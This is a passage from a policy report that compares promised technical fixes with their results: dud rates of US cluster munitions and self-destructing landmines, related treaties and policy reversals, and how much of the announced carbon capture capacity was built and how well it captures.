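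Another transfer was pending in August 2026. Türkiye had asked for permission to send Ukraine about 50,000 American-designed rockets, missiles and shells containing more than 10 million submunitions. Most of the submunitions are in artillery shells of a type the US Army retired in 1994. A 2.35% failure rate would leave roughly 240,000 duds, and a 14% rate would leave 1.4 million.

The State Department told Congress it was prepared to approve the deal. American consent would take effect automatically unless both chambers voted to block it within 15 days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026). The House was in recess until 31 August and the Senate until 14 September.

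### A replacement arrives from Israel

The Pentagon ordered a new cluster shell on 30 September 2025, almost seven years after the original deadline. It awarded the contract without competition to Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons From Israel* put the value at $210 million over three years. The contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million, according to a letter from five members of Congress that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) published.

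The shell, called the XM1208, is the American version of the M999, the nine-bomblet shell that investigators identified in Lebanon in 2025. Its bomblets explode in the air, and each scatters about 1,200 tungsten fragments. The designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%, with several fuzes and a self-destruct feature as backups.

Nobody outside the programme can yet check whether they succeeded. An army spokesman told The Intercept that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. But since 2017 that policy has accepted "advanced features" in place of a 1% failure rate, so compliance does not show that the shell meets that rate. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs a company that analyses munitions, said there were no public data on how often the shell fails in the field. In March 2026 the five members of Congress asked the Pentagon for its estimate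 of the dud rate and the test conditions behind it.

The table compares the XM1208 with the M483A1, an older American shell that carries 88 bomblets.

| Shell | Bomblets per shell | Assumed failure rate | Duds per 100 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| M483A1 | 88 | 14% (highest rate in the army's 2000 study) | about 1,230 |
| M483A1 | 88 | 2.35% (Kahl's upper limit for the Ukraine shells) | about 210 |
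| XM1208 | 9 | 10% (roughly the M85's rate in Lebanon) | 90 |
| XM1208 | 9 | 1% (upper limit of the design goal) | 9 |

Even if the XM1208 failed ten times as often as promised, it would leave fewer than half as many duds as the older shell would at Kahl's figure. This assumes armies fire the same number of each shell, which they may not.

The new shell has not yet replaced the old stock. Under the 2017 policy, commanders can keep their older weapons until they have enough new ones, and nobody has set a date for that.

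### What the treaty exempted

In December 2001 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs, asked a group of experts to consider technical fixes for cluster munitions, among other subjects. The discussion continued for five years. In November 2006, three months after the war in Lebanon, 25 governments formally supported negotiating a ban within the CCW, but the treaty's conference rejected the proposal. Norway immediately announced separate talks, and 107 countries adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin eighteen months later.

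The speed of those separate talks suggests that the years of expert discussion had delayed a ban among the countries willing to accept one. But the Lebanon war, which had just shown the damage that cluster munitions could do, may also explain the speed. Norway might have found far fewer partners in 2003, before the war.

The treaty text leaves out some weapons that scatter explosive submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five conditions that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) set in Article 2:

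1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each submunition can detect and attack a single target.
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 fails every condition. It is far too light, each shell holds too many, and it has no target sensor or electronic safety features.

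The exemption sets five conditions on a weapon's design but no maximum failure rate. An inspector can check the design by counting and weighing the submunitions and examining how they work. Failure rates vary with the ground, the gun and the age of the ammunition, and governments had already spent years arguing over test results. The conditions also limit the harm from submunitions that do explode, because a weapon with a few target-seeking submunitions does not scatter explosions across a whole field.

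The CBU-105 would have met a 1% rule if the Pentagon's figure was right. But it carries ten submunitions, and the treaty exempts only weapons with fewer than ten. The XM1208 has fewer than ten, but treaty members cannot use it either, because it scatters fragments over an area instead of attacking single targets. Germany and Sweden, both treaty members, could keep making artillery shells with two sensor-guided submunitions each.

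This approach has its own weakness, because the treaty would not prohibit a weapon that met all five conditions but still failed often.

### Why the rival protocol failed

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed out of the Dublin talks. Within the CCW, governments kept negotiating a weaker agreement that these countries might accept. The final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones with a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, so the M85 would probably have been permitted. Countries could have delayed some of the limits for up to 12 years.

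The CCW decides by consensus. About fifty governments, many of them members of the Dublin treaty, opposed the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons that the treaty had just banned. The talks collapsed in November 2011.

Countries with most of the world's stockpiles were not going to join the Dublin treaty, and the objectors gave up a protocol that might have made some of them destroy their oldest weapons. An American defence official could not have cancelled a treaty obligation with a memo, as Shanahan did with the 2018 deadline. But the protocol's 12-year delay would have run beyond 2023, and its single-safeguard rule would have allowed a type of fix that had already done badly in Lebanon. Cost was also an obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service, China, Russia and South Korea had said they could not afford to replace all their submunitions with "smart"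 ones. The objectors' choice looks defensible, but it left the largest owners without any treaty limit on these weapons.

### What the ban changed

Treaty members have largely done what they promised. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), which summarises the campaigners' annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since the treaty was adopted in 2008. By 2026, 42 members had destroyed 179 million submunitions, and no member had any declared stock left.

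Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions also had a deadline for destroying their stockpiles, normally eight years after the treaty took effect for them. To extend it, a government had to give the other members a detailed explanation and a plan, then win a vote, whereas the Pentagon could extend its own deadline without asking anyone.

Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. In pointing to better safety technology, Lithuania used the promise of a fix to argue for leaving a ban that was already in force. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. The treaty still had 112 full members in September 2026.

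The planned transfer from Türkiye could conflict with the treaty obligations of another member, Bulgaria. Some of the companies handling the transfer are Bulgarian, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the *Monitor*. The treaty forbids members to transfer cluster munitions or help anyone else do so.

Countries outside the treaty still use and produce cluster munitions. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen countries still make them or reserve the right to, and the *Monitor* found evidence of new production in nine. It recorded at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, nearly 240% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). At least 927 of them were in Ukraine.

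Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties and unexploded remnants caused 117. Even perfect fuzes would therefore have prevented only about one in nine of that year's recorded casualties. Remnants account for a much larger share of the casualties recorded since the 1960s, about three-quarters.

The ban has had some influence on countries that never joined. Elbit acquired the M999 when it bought the shell's developer, but stopped making it after investors in treaty countries objected. By then the Israeli government had set up Tomer, which had no such restriction and later took over production for the American order.

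The last confirmed American use of cluster munitions was a single strike in Yemen in 2009. The *Monitor* could not verify reports that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran. Stigma may explain some of this restraint, but American forces have also rarely fought the kind of enemy these weapons suit best, such as massed troops and tanks. In December 2025 the United States and Russia were the only countries to vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, the first time the United States had done so.

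## Did self-neutralising landmines work, and did the United States join the ban?

The United States made two promises about landmines. In 1998, Berger committed the country to joining the Ottawa Convention once there were alternatives to antipersonnel mines. The other promise was that newer mines would make themselves harmless within months.

Ordinary landmines endanger civilians for years even when they work as intended, unlike bomblets, which do so only if they fail. Older American landmines, which soldiers lay by hand, stay active for years unless somebody clears them or sets them off. The technical fix was therefore a mine that stays active for only a limited time.

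### A clock and a battery

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how American self-destructing mines operate. Aircraft, guns or ground dispensers scatter the mines over the surface. To arm, each mine needs a physical signal at launch, such as the spin of a shell, and an electronic signal that also sets its lifetime, usually to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

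After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and explode immediately. The others stay active until a person or vehicle sets them off or they self-destruct, which happens after 80% to 100% of the set time. A four-hour mine may therefore explode as early as 3 hours and 12 minutes.

If the clock fails, self-deactivation is the backup. The fuze needs electricity to fire, and the Pentagon says the battery dies within 90 to 120 days. Some other mines self-neutralise, which means a mechanism disables the fuze at a set time without exploding the mine. Both methods leave the explosive on the ground.

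In principle, this is a better backup than the M85's slow-burning fuse, because once activated, a mine's battery runs down even if the clock fails, and no part has to move or ignite.

### The 1996 reliability rule

Governments wrote both features into the Amended Mines Protocol, a revised set of landmine rules that they agreed in May 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its Technical Annex sets two limits for antipersonnel mines that an army scatters from a distance:

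1. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
2. With the backup included, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

A country that could not comply at once could delay applying these limits to its existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. The grace period ended in December 2007.

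If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, and 1% of those still have a working battery after 120 days, then one mine in 1,000 still works (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Under the two limits, an army that activates 100,000 mines may leave up to 10,000 intact on the ground, including up to 100 that still work.

This calculation uses the backup's failure rate among mines whose clock has failed. If engineers measure the backup on ordinary mines, they have to assume that the two failures are independent. A shared cause can make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose that five mines in 1,000 have a circuit fault that stops the clock and also slows the battery's drain enough for it to outlast the 120 days. Those five will still be active then, even if all the others shut down as designed.

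Some shared faults make the mine safer, however. If the battery is dead from the start, the mine cannot self-destruct and remains intact, but a passer-by cannot set it off.

### What 67,000 tests could show

The Pentagon claimed that its mines were far more reliable than the protocol required. It said that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999%. If both figures were right and the failures were independent, one mine in a billion would still work after 120 days. The Pentagon based the figures on 14 years of proving-ground trials of nearly 67,000 mines, after which it found no live ones.

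The trials are good evidence for the first figure, at least on a proving ground. If one mine in 10,000 stayed live, testers would get through 67,000 mines without finding a live one only about once in 800 attempts. But the trials cannot establish the second figure. At a true failure rate of one in 100,000, testers would see no failures in 67,000 mines about half the time, and they would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to claim that rate with 95% confidence. The trials would also have tested the backup only rarely, because a clock that fails once in 10,000 times would have failed only about seven times in the whole programme.

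According to the army's own field manual from the same period, 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. GAO also found an army study from 2000 that put the dud rate of the RAAM, an artillery-fired antitank mine, at more than 7% for the version with a short timer and more than 10% for the version with a long one.

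### What the contractor found in Kuwait

American forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircraft dropped almost all of them in Gator cluster bombs, which mix antitank mines with antipersonnel mines meant to stop soldiers from clearing a path. Marine artillery fired 432 antitank mines (RAAMs) and 432 antipersonnel mines (ADAMs). About three-quarters of the total were antitank mines.

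After the war, the Kuwaiti government divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. An American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), took a sector of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. It employed more than 500 people, including about 150 retired American military bomb disposal experts. They reported 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed and about 118,000 dud bomblets.

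| Type of mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in the CMS sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| RAAM, antitank | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 |
| **Total** | **117,634** | **1,977** |

If one mine in 10,000 had failed, as claimed, the whole war should have left about 12 duds. The failure rate in the army's own field manual implies between 2,400 and 5,900, which is roughly consistent with the contractor's count for one sector.

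In response to a draft of GAO's report, the Department of Defense said that data from the contractor, CMS, were unreliable. It had strong evidence in one case, where CMS had reported 746 RAAM duds although the Marines had fired only 432 RAAMs. The department said that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also said that GAO had mixed up landmines with other unexploded weapons and concluded too much from a single war.

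GAO answered that the department had offered no figures of its own. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation in 1992 and judged its records thorough and accurate. The army had since used the same CMS data to estimate the cost of cleaning up a battlefield. CMS had no obvious reason to inflate its count, because Kuwait paid it by the area it cleared, not by the number of items it found.

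The RAAM discrepancy remains unexplained. CMS had labelled those 746 mines as M75s, a type the Pentagon said it had not used. But the army had 43,900 M75s in the region and was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of an unknown type. That might account for the extra duds, but nobody has confirmed it.

Even without the disputed mines, Gator mines alone left 1,046 reported duds, compared with about 12 expected at the Pentagon's claimed failure rate. For that rate to be right, CMS would have to have misidentified about 99% of the reported duds. Some Pentagon experts wondered whether American forces had used many more mines than they recorded, but that cannot explain the difference. The entire American stock in 1990 held about 694,000 Gator mines, and dropping all of them would have produced 69 duds at the claimed rate.

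*Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, uses the GAO comparison to put the failure rate at 150 times what the Pentagon had reported. The raw totals give a ratio of about 165 and the Gator figures alone give about 90, but neither is a true failure rate. The real ratio could be higher, because the contractor searched only one sector of Kuwait and nobody knows how many duds lay elsewhere, including in Iraq. Any misidentified items would lower it.

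### Could the duds still kill?

A mine that has failed to explode may still be active, may have a dead battery, or may never have armed. CMS's totals do not separate these groups. The difference is important to the Pentagon's claim because the Pentagon's trials looked for live mines.

Tests of Gator suggest that many of the Kuwaiti duds had never armed. About 99% of the mines tested survived hitting the ground, and of those, 97% of the antitank mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gator mines used in the Gulf War would have been left unarmed on the ground. The contractor could therefore have found a thousand duds even if the clocks in the armed mines had worked almost perfectly.

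A test of another system, Volcano, supports the same conclusion. Of 564 mines, 66 failed in some respect, including 24 duds that had not armed and only one that could still explode. One live mine in 564 is a far lower rate than 25 duds in 564, but it is well above one in 10,000, although a single case is weak evidence.

Former CMS staff, almost all of them experienced in bomb disposal, told GAO that Gator duds could have exploded if someone disturbed them. They also believed they had seen duds go off with no apparent cause more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have been dead for months. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off. If they were right, a dead battery does not make a mine safe, because heat can set off the explosive without the fuze. In one Gator test, an antitank mine did not respond to its target but activated when someone picked it up and shook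 it.

Bomb disposal teams therefore have to treat every dud as dangerous. Their procedure for Gator was to stay away for 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50% margin, and then blow up the remaining mines from a distance. A farmer cannot safely plough a field containing unarmed mines until a team has destroyed them.

Even so, the fix removed most of the long-term danger left by an ordinary minefield. If 5% of self-destructing mines stay on the ground and most of those cannot fire, the long-term risk is a small fraction of that from the same number of older mines. The Gulf War count is consistent with the Amended Mines Protocol, which allows a 10% failure rate for self-destruction. The count contradicts the Pentagon's figure for self-destruction, but it gives little evidence of how often the batteries failed to run down.

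The fix also did not make mines safer while they were active. For up to 15 days, either a child or a soldier can set off a working mine, and then it explodes at a time nobody nearby can predict. FCNL quotes a Ukrainian whose farm was hit by Russian self-destructing mines and who heard them explode about every 50 minutes into the following night.

Some American commanders avoided using mines for fear of killing their own soldiers. GAO quotes army reports that units had driven through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about, because the air force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording where the mines fell. The services attributed none of their 1,364 Gulf War casualties to American mines, although records for some explosions were too vague to rule them out. They also had no evidence that the mines had caused any enemy losses.

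### The promise to sign by 2006

The Ottawa Convention bans all antipersonnel mines, whether or not they self-destruct, so improving the mines' timers and batteries would not have allowed the United States to join. The Pentagon had to find a replacement for them. In June 1998, a month after Berger's letter to Leahy, Clinton ordered it to develop alternatives to all antipersonnel mines, including self-destructing ones, so that their use outside Korea would end by 2003, and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006.

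By 2002 the Pentagon planned to spend a little over $900 million on four efforts, according to GAO. Much of the money was for work that had stalled.

| Programme | Budget | Design | Status in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man-in-the-loop" system | over $507 million | A soldier watches the field and fires each munition by remote control | On hold, not expected by 2006 |
| Replacements for mixed systems | about $230 million | Gator, Volcano and a third system without their antipersonnel mines | Not expected by 2006 |
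| RADAM | about $145 million | One artillery shell with seven antitank and five antipersonnel mines | Possibly to be discontinued |
| Long-term alternatives | $24 million | Included antitank mines that hop into gaps in a minefield | Not expected before 2015 |

The man-in-the-loop system could have satisfied the Ottawa Convention, which bans mines that a victim sets off but not munitions that a soldier fires on command. But the army also wanted a switch that would let the munitions explode on contact, without a soldier's command. The army acknowledged in its own engineering handbook that this would break the treaty. The programme stopped while officials waited for a decision about the switch.

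RADAM was even harder to reconcile with a ban on antipersonnel mines, since each shell would have carried five of them. But Clinton's order had called for RADAM, and the Pentagon inferred that it had to give up only "pure" antipersonnel systems, those without antitank mines. The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint about the convention, which lets an army fit an antitank mine with a device that explodes when someone tampers with the mine. The separate antipersonnel mines in American systems did much the same job, but the convention banned them. Still, a government could not sign the convention and keep RADAM, as the army's handbook also recognised.

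In May 2002 the Pentagon told GAO that it would miss both of Clinton's dates. In February 2004, almost two years before the later date, the Bush administration gave up the goal of joining the treaty. It promised instead to stop using persistent mines, those that do not switch themselves off, after 2010. Unlike the treaty, this promise covered antitank mines, but it let American forces keep self-destructing antipersonnel mines indefinitely. The army later fielded part of the fix, a remotely controlled system called Spider, but by then the government had withdrawn the promise that depended on it.

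Meeting Berger's condition depended on more than engineering. The technology for a soldier to fire a munition by remote control was not especially unusual, and the military's wish for an option to detonate on contact held up the programme at least as visibly as any technical problem. An alternative that gave commanders everything a landmine did was always likely to include detonation on contact, which the treaty prohibited.

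Little evidence suggests that the promise itself kept the United States out of the treaty. Clinton refused to sign in 1997, before Berger wrote his letter, mainly because of the defence of South Korea and the mixed antitank systems. The promise may have eased pressure on the government between 1998 and 2004. It also gave the Pentagon a deadline and a budget that it probably would not have had otherwise.

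### Limits that each president could undo

American landmine policy has since changed with almost every president. Barack Obama banned the use of antipersonnel mines in 2014 except in defence of South Korea, according to *Trump shifts to authorize wider US military use of landmines*. Donald Trump cancelled the restriction in 2020. The White House said the restriction could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage", and that commanders would use only advanced mines designed to reduce unintended harm to civilians.

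Joe Biden restored the prohibition in June 2022, again with an exception for Korea, and said the United States aimed to join the treaty eventually. In November 2024 he agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and the Stimson Center notes that he approved a second batch twelve days later. The mines were self-destructing, but the transfers still broke an export moratorium that had held since 1992.

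Trump then reversed Biden's policy. In a memo dated 2 December, the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, removed all geographic limits on landmines and let senior regional commanders approve their use in major conflicts or other exceptional cases. It also stopped the destruction of mines that were still safe and usable. All activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. The memo sets no maximum failure rate beyond the limits in the Amended Mines Protocol, but it requires regular checks of the stockpile's reliability.

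Pete Hegseth, the secretary who signed the memo, ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. A month after that deadline, campaigners were still asking him, in Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), what the policy was. The interim rules apply until he signs a replacement.

In both 2020 and 2025, officials cited the fix when they lifted a restriction already in force. The 2025 memo argues that mines that reliably switch themselves off "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". These decisions are better evidence that a fix can weaken a restriction than anything from 1998. Officials gave military need as the main reason each time, though, and a president who wanted the mines back might well have lifted the limits without the safety features, which made the decision easier to defend.

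The letter to Hegseth also included questions about reports that American aircraft had dropped Gator mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. Photographs showed the BLU-91/B, the same antitank mine that CMS had reported finding in Kuwait. Human Rights Watch treated the reports as unconfirmed. According to Common Dreams, Iranian state media said the objects had killed at least one person. The Pentagon did not answer journalists' questions. The Ottawa Convention does not cover antitank mines, but Gator bombs normally also carry antipersonnel mines.

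The army is also modernising the Volcano system. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that soldiers in Michigan tested a version on a driverless truck in May 2026. A full load of 960 mines can cover about 32 acres. If the mines failed as often as they did in the test GAO described, each load would leave about 43 duds, one or two of them live.

### Countries that accepted the ban without waiting

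The countries that signed the Ottawa Convention in the 1990s did not wait for an alternative. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that members had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines by 2024, and credits the treaty with lower production and a virtual end to the trade. By 2025, 31 members had finished clearing their territory, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*.

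For many years the United States behaved much like a member of the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, exported none until 2024, and gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. This suggests that American forces could manage for long periods without mines, even though their government kept saying they needed them. But they rarely faced an enemy capable of a large armoured attack in those years, so this does not prove that they could do without mines in a war over Korea.

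The greatest practical difference between American policy and the treaty was that the United States kept a stock of mines. FCNL puts the current stock at about three million antipersonnel mines, which commanders can use as soon as a memo allows it. A treaty member has to destroy its stock and give six months' notice before leaving, and it remains bound by the treaty if it is at war when the notice runs out.

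Five countries have left the treaty, the first to do so since it took effect in 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited regional security as their reason for leaving. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines, and Poland has said it may need a million.

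Ukraine could not withdraw from the treaty during the war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending it. The other members replied that the treaty does not permit suspension. The annual *Landmine Monitor* found that Russia, which never joined the treaty, and Ukraine had both used antipersonnel mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the *Monitor* counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, 84% of them civilians.

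These withdrawals arguably support the American position, since five governments gave up a weapon before they had a full substitute and took it back when they felt threatened. A ban may last longer if soldiers have another way to defend a border. But the five had gone without antipersonnel mines for years, and 162 countries still belong to the treaty, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined while the five were leaving. The United States, which made its signature depend on finding an alternative, never signed.

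For the five countries that left the ban, the Amended Mines Protocol is now the main legal restriction on antipersonnel mines. Mines they scatter by aircraft or artillery must meet the 10% and one-in-1,000 limits. Mines they lay by hand need no self-destruct device if soldiers fence, mark and guard the minefield.

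## How much of the promised carbon capture was built, and how well did it work?

Companies never built most of the carbon capture and storage (CCS) plants they announced. Self-destructing bomblets and mines, by contrast, already existed when governments promised to rely on them, so people argued mostly about how often they failed. A capture project needs a chemical plant beside the source of the gas, usually a pipeline, and suitable rock underground, so it can fail long before anyone measures its performance.

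In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, assumed that steel and cement plants would be capturing about 195 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2021. The plants' actual capture capacity is just under 1 million tonnes a year, according to *The zero-emissions resource pool*.

### How capture works, and why coal is harder than gas

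Clean Air Task Force's *Carbon capture and storage* (2024), a review of 13 large projects by an environmental group that supports the technology, describes the usual process:

1. **Capture.** Fans push the gas into a tall tower, where it meets a solution of amines, organic chemicals that bind carbon dioxide. Pumps move the solution to a second vessel, where steam heats it until it releases almost pure carbon dioxide.
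2. **Compression.** Compressors squeeze the carbon dioxide until it is nearly as dense as a liquid.
3. **Transport.** A pipeline, or sometimes a ship, carries it to the storage site.
4. **Storage.** Wells inject it into porous rock, typically one to three kilometres down. The rock may hold salty water, or it may be an old oil field, where the injected gas also pushes out more oil.

Oil companies use about three-quarters of all captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil, according to Gabbatiss's *Q&A* (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

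Capture is cheap at a gas-processing plant because the company has to separate the carbon dioxide anyway. Raw natural gas can be as much as 80% carbon dioxide, and producers generally have to cut that to 3% or less before they can sell it. Most then vent the carbon dioxide. To store it instead, they only need to add compressors, a pipe and a well. The owner of Sleipner, a Norwegian gas platform in the North Sea, has stored carbon dioxide this way since 1996 because Norway taxes offshore emissions. By the end of 2022, the company had stored more than 19 million tonnes there.

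A coal plant has no commercial reason to separate its carbon dioxide. Its exhaust is mostly nitrogen at ordinary air pressure, with only 10% to 15% carbon dioxide, so the capture equipment has to be larger and use more energy than it would for a more concentrated gas at higher pressure. The exhaust also carries ash and sulphur compounds that can clog the equipment or spoil the amines that absorb the carbon dioxide. At Boundary Dam, a coal plant in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, one generating unit can supply 150 megawatts to the grid, but only about 115 when its capture system is on.

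### How many projects companies completed

Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, looked at 149 projects worldwide that were meant to be storing carbon dioxide by 2020. Developers had cancelled more than 100 of them or put them on indefinite hold. The cancelled and suspended projects would have captured over 130 million tonnes a year, more than three times what the world was capturing at the time.

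Completion rates varied widely by industry. More than 70% of the proposed gas-processing projects were operating, and about 60% of other industrial projects had gone ahead. In the power sector, nearly 90% of the proposed capacity was never built.

The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of more than 80%, yet companies had built 20 of the 39 American projects that the researchers studied in detail. The two figures cover different sets of projects. The 80% is for projects "essential to commercializing the technology", which seems to exclude established uses such as gas processing, while the 39 include them. The researchers also had to leave out 12 of the 51 American projects for lack of documents, and a project that ends early probably leaves fewer documents. But even if companies built none of those 12, they completed 20 of the 51, or 39%.

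Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive American carbon capture projects, and the owner of the other, the Kemper power plant in Mississippi, gave up on capturing carbon. So at least 19 of the 20 completed projects must have been among the 25 cheaper ones. Counting projects makes the record look much better than counting tonnes of carbon dioxide would, because a small ethanol plant counts as much as a giant power station.

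Abdulla and colleagues scored each of the 39 projects on 12 traits and used two statistical models to see which traits were associated with success. They also asked 14 experts to weigh the same traits. Three traits mattered in both models and in the experts' judgments: low capital cost, technology that companies had already used at scale, and a credible source of revenue. Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide for oil recovery.

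The experts ranked credible government incentives as the most important trait, but in one of the statistical models, successful projects relied less on incentives than failed ones did. This does not show that subsidies cause failure, since governments tend to subsidise large, risky flagship projects. With 12 traits and only 39 projects, the exact ranking is also fairly uncertain. Still, the pattern is unfavourable for coal, because capture plants at coal-fired power stations are expensive, relatively untried, and often have no buyer for the carbon dioxide they capture.

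Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, measured planned capacity instead of counting projects. Companies failed to build 88% of the capacity they had planned between 1972 and 2018, and over 90% in the electricity sector. If they had carried out the first wave of plans in full, the world could have captured about 270 million tonnes a year by the early 2020s, instead of the actual 40 million or so.

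The supplement to *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* lists high capital costs among the main obstacles. Capture equipment can double the capital cost of a power plant and raise the cost of its electricity by 50% or more, not counting transport and storage.

More recent plans involve a wider mix of industries. If each type of project fails as often as it did in the past, 76% of the capacity that companies had planned as of 2022 will go unbuilt. As an optimistic comparison, the researchers used early American nuclear power, another expensive technology that depended on government policy. Utilities left 45% of their planned nuclear capacity unbuilt.

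### How fast could capture grow?

A CCS project takes about five years on average from announcement to completion, so the plans that companies had announced by 2025 largely determine what can be running by 2030. Kazlou and colleagues estimated a range for that year:

| Assumption | Capacity in 2030, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Plans as of 2022, 88% not built | 70 |
| Plans as of 2022, 76% not built | 110 |
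| Plans as of 2022, 45% not built | 200 |
| Plans double by 2025, 45% not built | 370 |

They compared these figures with scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The median scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C has 900 million tonnes of capture capacity in 2030. The median 2°C scenario has 300 million, which is possible only near the top of the range.

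After 2030, CCS would have to grow at least as fast as wind power did in the 2000s to stay on track for 2°C. After 2040, it would have to grow faster than nuclear power did in the 1970s and 1980s, relative to the size of its market. Only 10% of the scenarios stay within all the limits based on these comparisons. Virtually all of those store less than 600 billion tonnes by 2100, while many others store far more, up to about 1,400 billion.

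Projections of how much carbon CCS could store depend on which earlier technology it is compared with. Power companies installed sulphur scrubbers, which clean the same kind of exhaust, faster than they built nuclear or wind power. If CCS grew as fast as scrubbers did and no project failed, storage by 2100 could reach 1,100 billion tonnes. But scrubbers cost at most a quarter as much and need no pipelines or storage sites, so the researchers reasonably treat this figure as an outer limit.

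### What a capture rate measures

A completed plant may still capture much less than its owner promised, and the phrase "90% capture" can hide this. It can refer to at least three different shares:

- **The gas that the capture unit treats.** Boundary Dam removes about 90% of the carbon dioxide from this gas, so the chemistry works as intended.
- **All the exhaust that the unit was meant to treat.** Boundary Dam captured only about 60% of this carbon dioxide between 2016 and 2020, because some of the exhaust bypassed the capture unit and the unit was sometimes out of service.
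- **Everything that the boiler or site emits.** Petra Nova, a capture project at a Texas coal plant, treats about 40% of the exhaust from one boiler. It removed 92.4% of the carbon dioxide from the gas it treated, which is about 37% of what the boiler produced while the system was running. The site has three other coal units.

Clean Air Task Force considers the second share the best test of a capture project, since engineers should not be blamed for exhaust they were not asked to treat. But the third share matters more for a government deciding whether CCS can replace a limit on emissions, because untreated exhaust also enters the atmosphere.

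The choice can greatly change a plant's apparent performance. Clean Air Task Force estimates that a project at Emirates Steel in Abu Dhabi captures 87% of the carbon dioxide in the gas it processes. IEEFA, an energy think tank critical of CCS, based its steel industry figure on the same project, and Gabbatiss gives that figure as 17%. The lower figure is presumably measured against far more of the steelworks' emissions.

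### Promised and actual capture

| Project | Source of the gas | Planned capture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Dam, Canada | Coal power | 3,200 tonnes a day, or 1.17 million a year without a break | 0.85 million tonnes in 2024, 0.72 million in 2025 |
| Petra Nova, United States | Coal power | Up to 1.4 million tonnes a year | 83% of the planned volume in 2017–2019, then a three-year shutdown |
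| Gorgon, Australia | Gas processing | 3.4 to 4 million tonnes a year | 1.33 million tonnes in 2024–25 |
| Quest, Canada | Hydrogen production | At least 1 million tonnes a year | Met in most years, narrowly missed in 2020 and 2022 |
| Kemper, United States | Coal power | Up to 3 million tonnes a year | About 20 days of capture tests |

**Boundary Dam** began capturing carbon dioxide in October 2014. Fine ash from the local coal soon clogged the equipment, and the amines broke down faster than expected. SaskPower, the provincial utility that owns the plant, added water sprays and spare equipment so that staff could clean one part while another kept running. Foaming and biological growth in the absorber tower later caused more trouble. The operators have also sometimes chosen to capture less, either to sell more electricity or because the oil field needed less carbon dioxide.

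The plant had its best calendar year in 2024, when it was available 85% of the time, according to SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2025). Its output fell by 15% the following year. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026) puts the total captured since 2014 at 7.33 million tonnes, or about 56% of what the plant would have captured running constantly at its design rate.

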